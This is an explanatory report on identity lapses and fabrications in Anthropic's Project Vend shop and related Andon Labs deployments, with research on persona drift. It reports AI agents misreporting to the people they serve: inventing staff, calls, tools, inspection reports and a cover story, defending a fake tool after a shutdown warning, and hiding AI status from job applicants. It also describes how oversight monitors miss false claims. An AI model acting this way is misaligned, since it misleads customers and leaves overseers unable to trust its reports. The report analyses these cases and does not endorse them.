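# Identity and coherence lapses in Anthropic's Project Vend, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to later models

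## What was Project Vend, and what changed between its phases?

Project Vend is an experiment in which a language model runs a small, real shop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, opened the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2025. A Claude-based agent nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff.

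In phase one, which lasted about a month in spring 2025, Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It lost money, and for about a day it claimed to be a person in a blazer. In phase two it ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, with more tools, set procedures and two more AI agents alongside it, and the business began to make money. Most of what outsiders know about phase one comes from Anthropic's report *Project Vend*, published on 27 June 2025. The main source for phase two is Anthropic's report of 18 December 2025, which has the same main title.

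Anthropic ran Project Vend because, in its view, a model's economic use depends on whether it can work for days or weeks without a person stepping in. Andon Labs had already built a test of this, Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business that it released in February 2025. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview of June 2026, Andon Labs' founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund recalled that they built the real shop from almost exactly the same code, replacing the simulated parts, and had a first version within about three days.

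### How a language model keeps a shop

A language model takes in a stretch of text and produces more text. It has no hands and no bank account, and it carries nothing over from one call to the next. To turn it into a shopkeeper, engineers write an ordinary program around it, which runs in a loop:

1. The program assembles a text: the standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the latest messages and events, and a description of the tools the model may use.
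2. The model answers, either with a message for somebody or with a request to use a tool, such as a web search.
3. The program delivers the message or runs the tool, and adds the result to the text.
4. The program calls the model again with the longer text.

When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, Claudius quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods. A task like this takes several turns of the loop. The request comes in, the model writes a search query, the program returns the results, and the model reads them and writes a reply. Running a shop for weeks means repeating this loop many times.

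Tooling, or scaffolding, is everything around the model that the operators can change: the instructions, tools, memory, procedures and any other agents. It matters so much because the model has only the information the program gives it. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs admits that for a time its link to the messaging service Slack passed on nothing about users except their names. The agent therefore could not distinguish two people with the same name, however intelligent the model was.

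Each model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at one time, and weeks of messages, search results and orders far exceed it. The first Vending-Bench used a sliding window, which dropped the oldest text as new text came in. Phase one shared most of that code, so Claudius presumably lost access to its oldest text in the same way.

To work around its limited context window, Claudius had tools to save notes and read them later. Anthropic gives the shop's balance and projected cash flow as examples of what it saved. By August 2025, Andon Labs was also asking its agents, in a daily message, to reflect on their goals and actions. It gave them private notes and told them nobody else could see these, but it monitored the notes.

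Notes help only if the model writes down the right information and later looks it up. According to Andon Labs, many of the false statements its agents make to customers occur because the correct information no longer fits in the context window or the agent does not use a tool to check. Notes can also be false from the start, as in the blazer episode, when Claudius's notes recorded a meeting that never took place. When the model later reads such a note, it has no obvious way to distinguish it from a true one.

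### The phase-one shop

The shop was a small refrigerator with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The Russian business newspaper Vedomosti adds in *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026) that there were no locks. Customers paid by phone and helped themselves, and Claudius had no way to notice theft.

Anthropic published part of the system prompt. It described the model as "the owner of a vending machine" whose task was to make profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and stated that the model would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It gave the model a name, an email address, a street address for the machine and another for "your home office and main inventory". Later, it described the model as "a digital agent" that could have humans at Andon Labs do physical tasks at an hourly rate and could ask them questions for free.

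One line of the instructions correctly described what Claudius was, but most of the surrounding detail would suit a human trader just as well. The prompt also described a machine with about ten products per slot, which seems to be a leftover from the simulation, since the actual shop was a fridge.

Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change checkout prices and talk to customers over Slack. It also had an email tool for asking Andon Labs to restock the shop and for writing to wholesalers, but the tool could not send real email. Andon Labs played the wholesaler, and nobody made this clear to the model. According to Vedomosti, the researchers kept Claudius away from real suppliers as a precaution.

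Anthropic concedes that parts of the setup were "somewhat deceptive", and mentions that Claudius was using Slack when its operators had told it that it was using email. An agent in this position would have had some grounds to doubt what it was told about its surroundings.

Claudius lacked several ordinary business tools. It had no customer records beyond its own notes, and its inventory system did not keep each item's purchase cost visible. Anthropic thought many of the mistakes came from such gaps, and called learning and memory "substantial challenges" in the first version.

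### What phase two added

After phase one, Anthropic switched to later Claude models and rewrote the agent's instructions based on how that phase had gone. It did not train a model specifically for shopkeeping or add new defences against people trying to manipulate the agent.

Several of the new tools addressed particular ways Claudius had lost money. The inventory system now always showed what it had paid for each item, which made it harder to sell below cost by accident. Payment links let it collect money before it placed an order. A customer relationship management system, in effect a database of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders, took over work Claudius had done with notes. Claudius could also check prices and delivery terms in a web browser, set itself reminders, and create feedback forms. It still had no access to a payment interface, so a human had to review each purchase.

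Anthropic added required checks along with the tools. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to use its research tools to check the price and delivery time before quoting either. This led to higher quotes and longer waits, and Anthropic counts the requirement among its most effective changes.

In the Latent Space interview, Backlund described another change relevant to coherence. In phase one, a single running agent had to jump between perhaps ten Slack conversations, each about a different order. For phase two, Andon Labs split Claudius into parallel branches of the same agent, each with its own context for one conversation. The branches shared a little memory so that customers would still feel they were talking to one shopkeeper. "Claudius" in phase two therefore refers to several streams of text, and a promise made in one may not be visible in another.

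Two more agents joined the business. Seymour Cash, the supervisor or "CEO", ran on the same underlying model as Claudius. It set targets through a special tool, and Claudius had to report back to it in a Slack channel for agents. The other agent, Clothius, made branded clothing and other custom goods, which had become some of the most frequent requests. It had its own design tools and could put an image on an object and order the result. Its best seller was an Anthropic stress ball. Clothius even made a profit on some tungsten cubes, a novelty item on which the shop had lost heavily in phase one. This became much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to do the engraving itself. Anthropic attributes part of Clothius's success to the clear division of work, which left Claudius to sell food and drink.

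The business also spread to a second machine in San Francisco and to Anthropic's offices in New York and London.

| Component | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4, later Sonnet 4.5 |
| Agents | Claudius alone | Claudius, Seymour Cash, Clothius |
| Handling of conversations | One running agent for all | Parallel branches with some shared memory |
| Instructions | Owner of a vending machine, told to make a profit | Revised after phase one, firmer on discounts |
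| Memory aids | Notes | Notes, customer database, reminders |
| Purchase costs | Not kept in view | Always visible in the inventory system |
| Web access | Search | Improved search and a browser |
| Taking payment | Venmo and self-checkout | Payment links added, so customers can pay before an order |
| Buying stock | Through Andon Labs, posing as wholesaler | Agents research suppliers, a human checks purchases |
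| Quoting for new products | No set procedure | Required check of price and delivery time |
| Sites | One shop in San Francisco | Two machines in San Francisco, one site each in New York and London |

### When the changes came

Anthropic gives few dates. Its chart of the shop's finances marks when the customer database, the second San Francisco machine, and the New York and London sites were added, but the report's text does not date the two model changes. Other sources narrow down the dates.

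- **13 March to 17 April 2025: phase one.** Vedomosti gives these dates. Anthropic's chart of the shop's net value, which appears in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*, covers the same five weeks, and the newspaper may simply have read the dates off it.
- **By 27 June 2025: better tools.** Anthropic wrote in its first report that Andon Labs had already improved the tooling since phase one and that Claudius had become more reliable. It did not list the improvements.
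- **Summer 2025: Sonnet 4 and the supervisor.** Anthropic released Sonnet 4 in May. In a message that Anthropic reprinted, Seymour Cash set a revenue target for "Q3", which places the supervisor between July and September if the agent had the calendar right.
- **Autumn 2025: probably Sonnet 4.5.** Anthropic released this model at the end of September. The shop stood in the maker's own office and could have had it early, so the release date is only a rough guide.
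- **Mid-November 2025: the newsroom.** The Wall Street Journal took in a machine of its own, as its reporter recounts in Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, the Hebrew version of her story. The first agent there ran on the old Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The August report by Andon Labs suggests that the supervisor may have started slightly earlier, around June. It describes a deployment in which two agents ran daily operations under a third, the CEO. The agents had worked together "for months" by 28 August, and the model in the excerpts was Claude Sonnet 4. The deployment closely matches Anthropic's shop, but Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of several companies and did not say which one this was. The business name doesn't settle it either. Claudius's firm was called "Vendings and Stuff", but the August report uses that name for both a Claude agent and an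 agent running on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model.

The sources disagree about which model was used in phase one. Petersson recalled it as Sonnet 3.5 in the Latent Space interview. Both of Anthropic's written reports give Sonnet 3.7, and the first appeared within about ten weeks of the events, so 3.7 is more likely correct. Petersson may have confused it with a Vending-Bench run on Sonnet 3.5 discussed a few minutes earlier in the interview.

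The division into phases is partly a convenience of reporting. Anthropic warns that there is "not a completely clean demarcation" between them, because it kept altering the setup throughout. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* shows Anthropic's weekly profit figures as one series from March to December 2025, with heavy losses in April and May and steady profit only from October. Some of those losses therefore came after phase one ended, in weeks that neither report describes closely. Anthropic also documents no period in the office shop when only the model changed, which limits what anyone can infer from a simple before-and-after comparison.

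Anthropic appears to have published no report on the shop since December 2025. Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace where AI agents bought and sold* describes Project Deal, a separate, later Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees for a week. The shop was still open in June 2026. Backlund told Latent Space that it was running on the latest Sonnet model, that Seymour Cash now handled new projects while Claudius took the daily requests, and that the agents could buy from Amazon by operating a computer themselves.

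### Terms for what went wrong

A **fabrication** is a person, event, tool or fact that the agent invents and presents as real. For example, for a time in phase one, Claudius told customers to send their payments to an account that did not exist. The term applies whether or not the agent intended to deceive, because Andon Labs found deception hard to tell apart from hallucination and forgetfulness in its own agents.

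A **coherence lapse** is a period when the agent loses track of its situation, goals or earlier decisions. For example, Claudius announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

An **identity lapse** is a coherence lapse about what the agent is. For example, Claudius promised to deliver products "in person" while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. An agent can fabricate things without being confused about what it is, but in the spring of 2025 Claudius did both, starting with an employee it invented.

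## What happened when the first shopkeeper said it was a person?

The blazer episode began on the afternoon of 31 March 2025 and ended some time on 1 April. If the dates on Anthropic's chart mark the start and end of phase one, 31 March was the nineteenth day of a 36-day run. Anthropic describes the order of events and quotes a few phrases from the messages. A journalist and an Anthropic manager later added details, and not all of them match.

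### From "Sarah" to the blazer

On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking plans with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but nobody of that name worked there. The claim seemed plausible because the system prompt had told Claudius that people at Andon Labs restocked the machine and answered questions. When a real employee pointed out the mistake, Claudius replied irritably and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

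*What Is Claude?*, a February 2026 New Yorker article by Lewis-Kraus, quotes several messages that seem to belong to the same dispute. In his account, customers had complained about unfulfilled orders. Claudius then wrote to Andon Labs' management about the "unprofessional language and tone" of an employee who was supposed to be helping, and threatened to consider other providers. It also said it had phoned the company's main office to complain, although it had no tool for making calls. Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund replied that Claudius seemed to have hallucinated the call and that the company didn't have a main office. Claudius answered that it distinctly recalled appearing at Andon Labs' headquarters "in person", at 742 Evergreen Terrace.

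That is the home address of the family in *The Simpsons*. In Anthropic's version, Claudius said during the overnight exchanges that it had gone there to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. Lewis-Kraus gives no purpose for the visit, but both accounts include the address and the words "in person". The identity lapse starts with this claim, because software can't attend a signing in person. The talk with Sarah and the phone call were false too, but software can hold a conversation or place a call.

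On the morning of 1 April, Claudius told customers it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The screenshot in The Decoder shows one of these messages, sent to an employee called Connor from a Slack account named "andon-vending-bot", in which Claudius claimed to be at the vending machine already. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests new models, gave a less exact version in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, published in November 2025. He recalled that an employee had asked about an order, and Claudius replied that they could come down to the eighth floor and would notice it by its clothes. CBS News uses the story to illustrate mistakes that Claudius "still" makes, but the message dates from phase one.

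Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius became alarmed by the confusion over its identity and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its email tool could not send real mail, so the messages probably reached the team only if somebody passed them on.

### How the episode ended

Claudius eventually noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic security. Claudius said it had learned there that somebody had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a real person. Anthropic states that no such meeting took place and that no part of the episode was a joke. Claudius explained the supposed joke to puzzled employees, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

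Claudius's recovery therefore depended on another fabrication. Employees had already told it the truth, and it had reacted with alarm. It returned to normal only once it had a story that made someone else responsible for its earlier claims. Claudius was right that it was not a person, but its reasons were false. Anthropic does not report that Claudius ever acknowledged inventing Sarah or the contract signing.

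The employees' correction may still have helped, since Claudius might not have produced an explanation without it. Anthropic says it does not know how the agent recovered. But an operator could hardly rely on this kind of recovery, because it depended on the date and left a false record in the notes that Claudius used as its memory. If Claudius looked up that entry later, it would have read that its operators had tampered with its beliefs.

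| What Claudius said or did | Kind of lapse | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed restocking with "Sarah" | Invented person and conversation | Andon Labs had no such employee |
| Threatened to change restocking firms | Hostile response to a correction | Does not apply: a threat, not a factual claim |
| Phoned Andon Labs' main office | Invented deed | There was no main office, and Claudius had no telephone |
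| Signed a contract at 742 Evergreen Terrace | Invented deed that requires a body | The address is fictional |
| Would deliver in a blazer and tie | Direct claim to a body | Claudius was software |
| Tried to email security many times | Alarm | Does not apply: an action, not a factual claim |
| Met Anthropic security | Invented event, saved in the notes | Anthropic says there was no meeting |
| Had been modified for an April Fool's joke | Invented excuse | Anthropic says there was no joke |

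### What could have caused it

Anthropic does not understand what triggered the confusion. Seven months after the episode, Graham told CBS News that his team was working on the question, "but we just genuinely don't know".

The invented conversation with Sarah may not need a special cause, because Claudius also made up ordinary business facts in phase one. For a time, it told customers to send payments to a nonexistent account on Venmo, an American payment app. Lewis-Kraus instead writes that Claudius itself made payments to the invented account, but Anthropic ran the shop and described the error within months, so its version is safer to rely on. In either version, Claudius confidently stated a falsehood without making any claim about its own nature. It is harder to explain why the fabrication about Sarah grew into a claim to be a person when the one about Venmo did not.

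The system prompt may have contributed, at most by making it easy for the model to play a human shopkeeper. It described the model as an owner with a name, an email address and a home office, and an owner might well sign contracts in person and drop off an order. But the same prompt also called Claudius a digital agent. As far as is known, the prompt stayed in place throughout phase one, and Anthropic reports only one episode of this kind.

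In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain why a language model could take on such a character. The model first learns to predict how texts continue, using an enormous body of writing. To do this well, it has to learn to imitate the people and characters in that writing, whom the researchers call personas. Later training refines one persona, the helpful Assistant, but the model still draws on the others. The article cites the blazer message as an example and attributes it to the many human personas that the model learned from.

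It also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's model o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and even to have made mistakes while physically using it. The tendency is therefore not limited to Claude or to a shopkeeping prompt. The theory also covers the shopkeeper's alarm, as Marks and colleagues suggest that models express distress because they predict that a human in the Assistant's position would.

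This explains the form of Claudius's error better than its timing. The human personas were available to the model on every day of phase one, so something else must explain why it adopted one on 31 March.

The order of the claims suggests that each one made the next more likely, since the model's own earlier messages are part of the text it continues. Once Claudius had described a conversation and a phone call, claiming to have visited an office was a fairly small step, and so was then claiming it could deliver snacks. Marks and colleagues describe a similar effect in attacks on a model's safety training. If an attacker makes the Assistant's answer begin with agreement, the model treats the Assistant as agreeing and continues in the same way.

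This explanation fits the beginning of the episode better than its end. By 1 April the text contained more claims to be human than ever, yet Claudius stopped making them. Perhaps the April Fool's story made this possible by explaining the earlier messages without requiring Claudius to be a person. This is speculation, but it resembles what Marks and colleagues propose for models that contradict themselves within a single answer. They compare such a model to an actor with inconsistent stage directions who tries and fails to play a believable character.

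False notes could have a similar effect over a longer period, but the only one Anthropic describes, about the security meeting, comes from the end of the episode. A note from an earlier day that listed Sarah as a contact would be strong evidence for this explanation. Without one, it is a possible but unsupported explanation of how the episode began.

Anthropic suggests that one factor may have been Claudius's discovery of some deceptive parts of its setup, such as the use of Slack in place of email. This could explain why Claudius became suspicious of Andon Labs when an employee denied that Sarah existed, and perhaps why its excuse was that its operators had secretly altered it. The discovery explains the blazer much less well. Anthropic also doesn't say when Claudius made the discovery, so it may have come after the first false claims.

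### Persona drift in long conversations

Anthropic's comments suggest that the length of the run may have contributed. It said the episode illustrated how unpredictable models are "in long-context settings". Researchers call a model's gradual departure from the character set by its training or instructions "persona drift". None of the studies below examined Claudius, so they can only show which explanations are plausible.

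In an early study, Li and colleagues (2024) found that models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, according to a summary in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). They suggest that the system prompt has less influence on the answer as a conversation grows because it makes up less of the text. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) adds that the model was LLaMA-2-70B talking to itself.

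It is unclear whether this effect would have made Claudius more or less likely to claim to be a person. A weaker system prompt would have weakened the reminder that Claudius was a digital agent, but also the instruction to act as a business owner. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites other work in which models eventually returned to their default way of responding. A Claude model says by default that it is an AI, so a fading prompt might have made Claudius less likely to claim to have a body.

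Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift inside the model. They worked with three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and proceeded as follows:

1. They instructed each model to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and to answer a fixed set of 240 questions in each role. The models also answered the questions as their ordinary selves.
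2. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes while it produces text, and averaged them for each character.
3. They subtracted the average for the role-played characters from the average for the ordinary Assistant. The result is a direction in the space of activations, which they named the Assistant Axis.
4. They measured how far along this axis later answers fell. A low value means that the model is behaving less like its usual Assistant.

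The researchers then pushed the models away from the Assistant end by altering the activations directly. Some of the results look a lot like the blazer message. When Qwen was prompted to be a debugger and a user asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. After the push, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. In the role of an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Qwen was the most likely of the models to invent a human life, while Gemma tended to take on non-human identities.

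Lu and colleagues chose 50 working roles for this experiment, such as lawyer and researcher, because models in these roles usually kept saying they were AI. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved similarly, telling it "you are the owner of a vending machine" would not normally be enough to make it claim a body.

To study conversations without any such push, the researchers had another AI model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual character in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Across 15,000 user messages, the content of the latest message was a good predictor of where the next answer fell on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect prediction), but a poor predictor of how far the model had moved since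 its previous answer (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the most recent message and much less on where it was before.

The start of the blazer episode is a poor match for the findings, because it concerned restocking a fridge, and practical requests were among the messages that kept these models steady. The employees' challenge on 1 April is a better match. Messages that press a model to reflect on its own nature were among those that caused drift, and Claudius became alarmed when people questioned whether it could wear clothes. The strong influence of the latest message might also help explain why Claudius could recover so abruptly. That influence is harder to reconcile with the idea that each false claim led to the next, although in a real conversation the user's messages also depend on what the model has already said. The findings come from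 15-turn conversations with no system prompt, which differ greatly from weeks of running a shop.

*ContextEcho* (2026) comes closer to Claudius's working conditions. It tested 23 models from 10 organisations on long coding sessions in which an agent uses tools. Some of the models drifted substantially, mainly in behaviour related to identity and tone, so practical work evidently does not always keep a model in character in a long session. Compaction, which shortens the history to save space, did not reliably undo the drift, but a single "anchor" largely restored the assistant's usual manner. The tests used transcripts from other systems, so the study does not show how far the full set of 23 models would drift through their own messages, which is the kind of drift that would matter most for Claudius.

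Length alone cannot explain the timing either. Phase one continued for 16 days after 1 April, and Anthropic reports no second identity lapse in that time. Claudius also probably had a sliding context window, so the amount of text the model saw would have stopped growing once the window was full. A long and crowded context may have made the lapse possible, but some particular message or missing piece of information probably set it off.

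Lu and colleagues tested a method that might make such lapses rarer, "activation capping", which prevents a model from moving too far from its usual character. At selected layers of the network, they replaced the activation h with h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0), where v is the Assistant Axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. The formula changes nothing while the model stays above τ, and moves it back to τ when it falls below. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used role-play to get around safety training, with no loss on four tests of general ability. The 60% figure counts only harmful answers, so it doesn't show how often capping would prevent a model from claiming to be human.

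### Role-play, and the limits of one case

A sceptic could object that Claudius was only playing a role, and Anthropic itself writes that the agent seemed to "snap into a mode of roleplaying as a real human". It is also reasonable to suspect a prank, because employees had tried to make Claudius misbehave from the start. But the trouble began the day before April Fool's Day, and Anthropic describes the employees who heard Claudius's explanation as baffled. Anthropic has not released the whole exchange, so outsiders cannot check whether some message invited Claudius to play a human.

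The objection can also mean that a language model is always playing some character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, the short version of the article by Marks and colleagues, takes a similar view and describes even the fully trained Assistant as "an enacted human-like persona". Calling the episode role-play still doesn't make it harmless, because on this view the model had switched to the wrong character in the middle of a job, while customers were waiting for their orders. The messages can't show whether anything in the model believed that it was wearing a tie, but an identity lapse only requires that the agent misstate what it is.

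The objection that this is an anecdote is harder to answer. The evidence is one episode involving one agent, and Anthropic chose which parts of it to publish. If such episodes occur at random and at a constant rate, one in 36 days is compatible, at 95% confidence, with anything from about one a week to one every four years. A later version of the shop could therefore run for several weeks without an identity lapse even if nothing had improved. The o3 example shows that other models also claim to have handled physical objects, but not how often an agent keeps up such a claim for hours while doing a job.

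Anthropic thought the episode gave developers a reason to consider how autonomous agents affect other people, since a customer or coworker could find such behaviour distressing. It was also concerned by how quickly Claudius had turned against Andon Labs. This reminded Anthropic of findings by its own alignment researchers, in which over-eager, self-righteous models behaved in ways that could harm legitimate businesses. It did not claim from this one example that the future economy would be full of AI agents with identity crises.

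Anthropic also worried that several agents built on similar models might fail for similar reasons, so that one odd failure could set off others. Phase one could not test this because Claudius worked alone.

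## Did later shopkeepers still invent people, objects and deeds?

Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has reported a second episode in which Claudius, unprompted, claimed to be a person. But agents running newer models in Andon Labs' other shops still invented things, namely a purchasing tool, a team of colleagues, a safety inspection and an order of tea.

### Why "none reported" is weaker than "none occurred"

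Anthropic mentions the blazer episode in the opening paragraph of its phase-two report but describes no repeat of it. Most of the mistakes it describes began with something a customer said. For example, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for a certain name for the new supervisor, and Claudius accepted this. In the report's clearest example of invention, Seymour Cash and Claudius celebrated a sales pipeline on four continents during an overnight exchange, although the shop had sites on only two.

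A lapse becomes public only if someone notices it and someone decides to publish it. Anthropic writes that "many other such stories" arose during phase two, but tells only some of them. Andon Labs' August 2025 safety report does not mention the blazer episode, even though it had happened on Andon Labs' own system five months earlier and Anthropic had already made it public.

Some false claims are harder to notice than others. Any customer can tell that a language model isn't wearing a tie, but they would have to know Andon Labs' staff to tell that Sarah did not exist. In phase two, agents also wrote much of the text to each other, some of it at night, and each branch of Claudius handled its own conversation, so people could easily have missed a few odd messages in one branch.

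Claudius probably did not spend another day telling the whole office that it was human. Its customers enjoyed catching it out, and Anthropic published other embarrassing stories about the shop, so a long, public repeat would likely have been noticed and reported. A shorter or less visible lapse could have gone unreported.

### What six quiet months would show

Even if every lapse had become public, their true rate would remain very uncertain. The Poisson distribution, which describes independent events at a constant average rate, gives a measure of this uncertainty. If lapses occur at a rate of λ per month, the chance of none in t months is e^(−λt).

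Phase one had one identity lapse. If its length is rounded to one month, the 95% interval for the rate is about 0.025 to 5.6 lapses a month. A rate below that range would give a less than 2.5% chance of seeing at least one lapse in a month, and a rate above it would give a less than 2.5% chance of seeing one or none.

Suppose the shop then ran for six months with no reported lapse. The table shows how likely that would be at several lapse rates within the interval, first if every lapse is reported and then if only half are.

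| True rate per month | About one lapse every | Chance of six quiet months, all lapses reported | Chance of six quiet months, half reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 40 months | 86% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 10 months | 55% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 2 months | 5% | 22% |
| 1 | month | 0.2% | 5% |
| 5.6 | 5 days | practically zero | practically zero |

If lapses usually became public, six months without a reported one would be strong evidence against a lapse every month, but very little evidence against one every three years.

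They would not establish that the later shop was more stable, either. If the rate of lapses had stayed the same and exactly one had occurred in seven months, the chance of it falling in the first month would be one in seven, or about 14%. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so coincidence could not be ruled out. Claudius would have needed 19 months without a lapse after phase one to meet the threshold.

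The six months are illustrative, since Anthropic does not say when phase two began. Calendar time may also be the wrong measure, because phase two had more machines and so probably more conversations each month. If every conversation carries some risk, the quiet period is better evidence than the table suggests. But splitting Claudius into branches could have removed the cause without the newer models, if the trouble in phase one came from a single agent switching between many conversations.

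### How Andon Labs monitored its other machines

Fabrication is easier to study than claims to be human because it happened more often. By late August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines at AI companies and related businesses and had used six language models to run them. More than 500 people had dealt with the agents. Total sales had passed $14,000, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit.

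Andon Labs staff could still read almost every conversation with a customer. They could not read everything else the agents produced, such as their reasoning, their use of tools and their messages to each other. Andon Labs therefore combined three methods:

1. Staff regularly checked the agents' Slack messages.
2. Other language models, called oversight agents, ran alongside the shopkeepers and reported obvious misconduct in real time. To save money, each one read only a short stretch of messages. The stretches overlapped, so that related messages would not end up in separate pieces.
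3. From time to time, staff exported the agents' history in much larger overlapping pieces and had a reasoning model search them for misbehaviour that only shows over a longer period.

Andon Labs admits that the oversight agents often could not check whether a shopkeeper was telling the truth, because they saw too little of the history. An agent's message that it has placed an order looks the same whether or not the order exists. This kind of monitoring would probably catch an obviously impossible claim, such as an AI saying it is wearing a blazer, sooner than an invented phone call.

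Customers tried to trick the agents too, usually several times a day at each site. Andon Labs welcomed this as an easy source of safety tests but conceded that it made the shops less realistic. The cases below therefore show what the agents could do under pressure, and they might be less common in an ordinary shop.

### The purchasing tool and the pricing team

Andon Labs' Backlund asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 how it was operating Amazon's website. The agent falsely claimed to have a script that logged in to Andon Labs' corporate account, put the product in the cart and stopped before payment so that a person could complete the purchase.

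Backlund told the agent that he didn't think it had this tool and asked whether it was lying. The agent answered that the script ran on a separate server, so it did not appear in the list of tools visible in Slack. When he asked for the name, the agent gave "amz_cart_stager", along with five inputs and a description of the results. Backlund then warned that Andon Labs might replace its model or shut the system down, and asked if it was completely sure. The agent promised to stop preparing carts but never admitted that it had no way to prepare them.

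A full context window or a forgotten check would not explain this case well, because the agent should have received the correct list of its tools with every call.

Another agent ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Backlund's co-founder Petersson told it that he was the only customer from outside the company and asked who on its team made sure prices were fair to everyone. The agent replied that a pricing and finance team with four roles reviewed every change. When Petersson asked for their names, the agent recognised in its reasoning that it had none to give and should not fabricate any, then settled on four "generic" ones. It presented Alex Martinez, Priya Patel, Maria Chen and Luis Gomez as real colleagues.

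Petersson also asked an agent on the same model for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. The agent noted in its reasoning that it could not fetch documents or send email. It then posted a made-up link and a summary, dated 31 July 2025, of an inspection that had found no fire hazards, and said it had emailed him the full report.

The reasoning makes forgetfulness an unlikely explanation for either answer. Even so, Andon Labs says only that these cases "more closely" resemble intentional deception. It found that in practically all its examples, an agent made something up to please a customer.

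The invented pricing team resembles Claudius's Sarah, but Petersson asked about the team and the inspection report as if they existed, which gave an agent eager to help a reason to make them up. Anthropic describes no question that invited Claudius to invent Sarah, and a false conversation about restocking would not obviously have pleased anyone. GPT-5 behaved more like Claudius in phase one when it defended its script, since Claudius had also stuck to its story when people challenged it.

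Neither of these is a Claude model, and Andon Labs anonymised the sites. The three cases therefore show that models other than Claude 3.7 Sonnet also fabricated things, but they cannot show how often Claudius did so in phase two.

Claude Sonnet 4 appears in the other five of the report's eight examples, which concern poor business judgement, such as the Happy Hour at which everything cost $1, and grandiose language. The example closest to fabrication began when a customer pretended to have a budget of $1 million for new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted an email to a computer science laboratory at MIT, describing the vending business as "a B2B services company" that was developing a service to source algorithms. This description was apparently the agent's own embellishment. The agent signed the email as "Operations Agent" and did not claim to be human. A human reviewer stopped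 the email.

There is evidence that Claude-based agents elsewhere fabricated things too, so this selection does not show that only OpenAI's models do so. In the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, for example, a Claude-based agent told staff about cash that was not there. Andon Labs gives no counts for each model, and says that its agents in general sometimes told customers false things about their orders. One agent set up its own board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman, but Andon Labs does not name the model.

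### Luna and Andon Market

The most recent evidence comes from Andon Market, a shop that Andon Labs opened in San Francisco on 1 April 2026. It sells books, candles, prints and games, and an agent called Luna manages it using Claude models. Andon Labs owns the shop, which is separate from Project Vend and has a different agent, a different task and human employees. The two are easy to confuse because the shop is a subsidiary of a company called Vendings and Stuff, as Claudius's business was, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

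Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the AI agent Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. It told Luna to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and hired a mural painter and the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras and communicates by email and telephone (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

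Luna began with two full-time employees. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, and that each of the company's AI-run businesses has a lead agent with other agents under it. News Anyway adds that an automated monitor compares Luna's behaviour with its system prompt and alerts Andon Labs if Luna breaks a rule.

#### Whether Luna said that it was an AI

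Luna held about 20 job interviews of five to 15 minutes each, with its camera off. It did not always tell applicants that they were talking to an AI, and Backlund told Observer that in some cases it had chosen not to. Luna told an Andon Labs employee that saying so up front "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

However, News Anyway reports that when an applicant remarked that they could not see its face, Luna answered at once that it was an AI and had no face. This is almost the reverse of the blazer episode. Luna's explanation for staying silent also depended on knowing that it was an AI, so its silence wasn't an identity lapse, though it may have misled applicants.

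Customers get clearer notice that Luna is an AI. Andon Market's website calls the shop San Francisco's "first AI-owned boutique", and Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* introduces Luna as an AI model. However, the website signs a motto "Luna, Owner", which is legally untrue because Andon Labs owns the shop.

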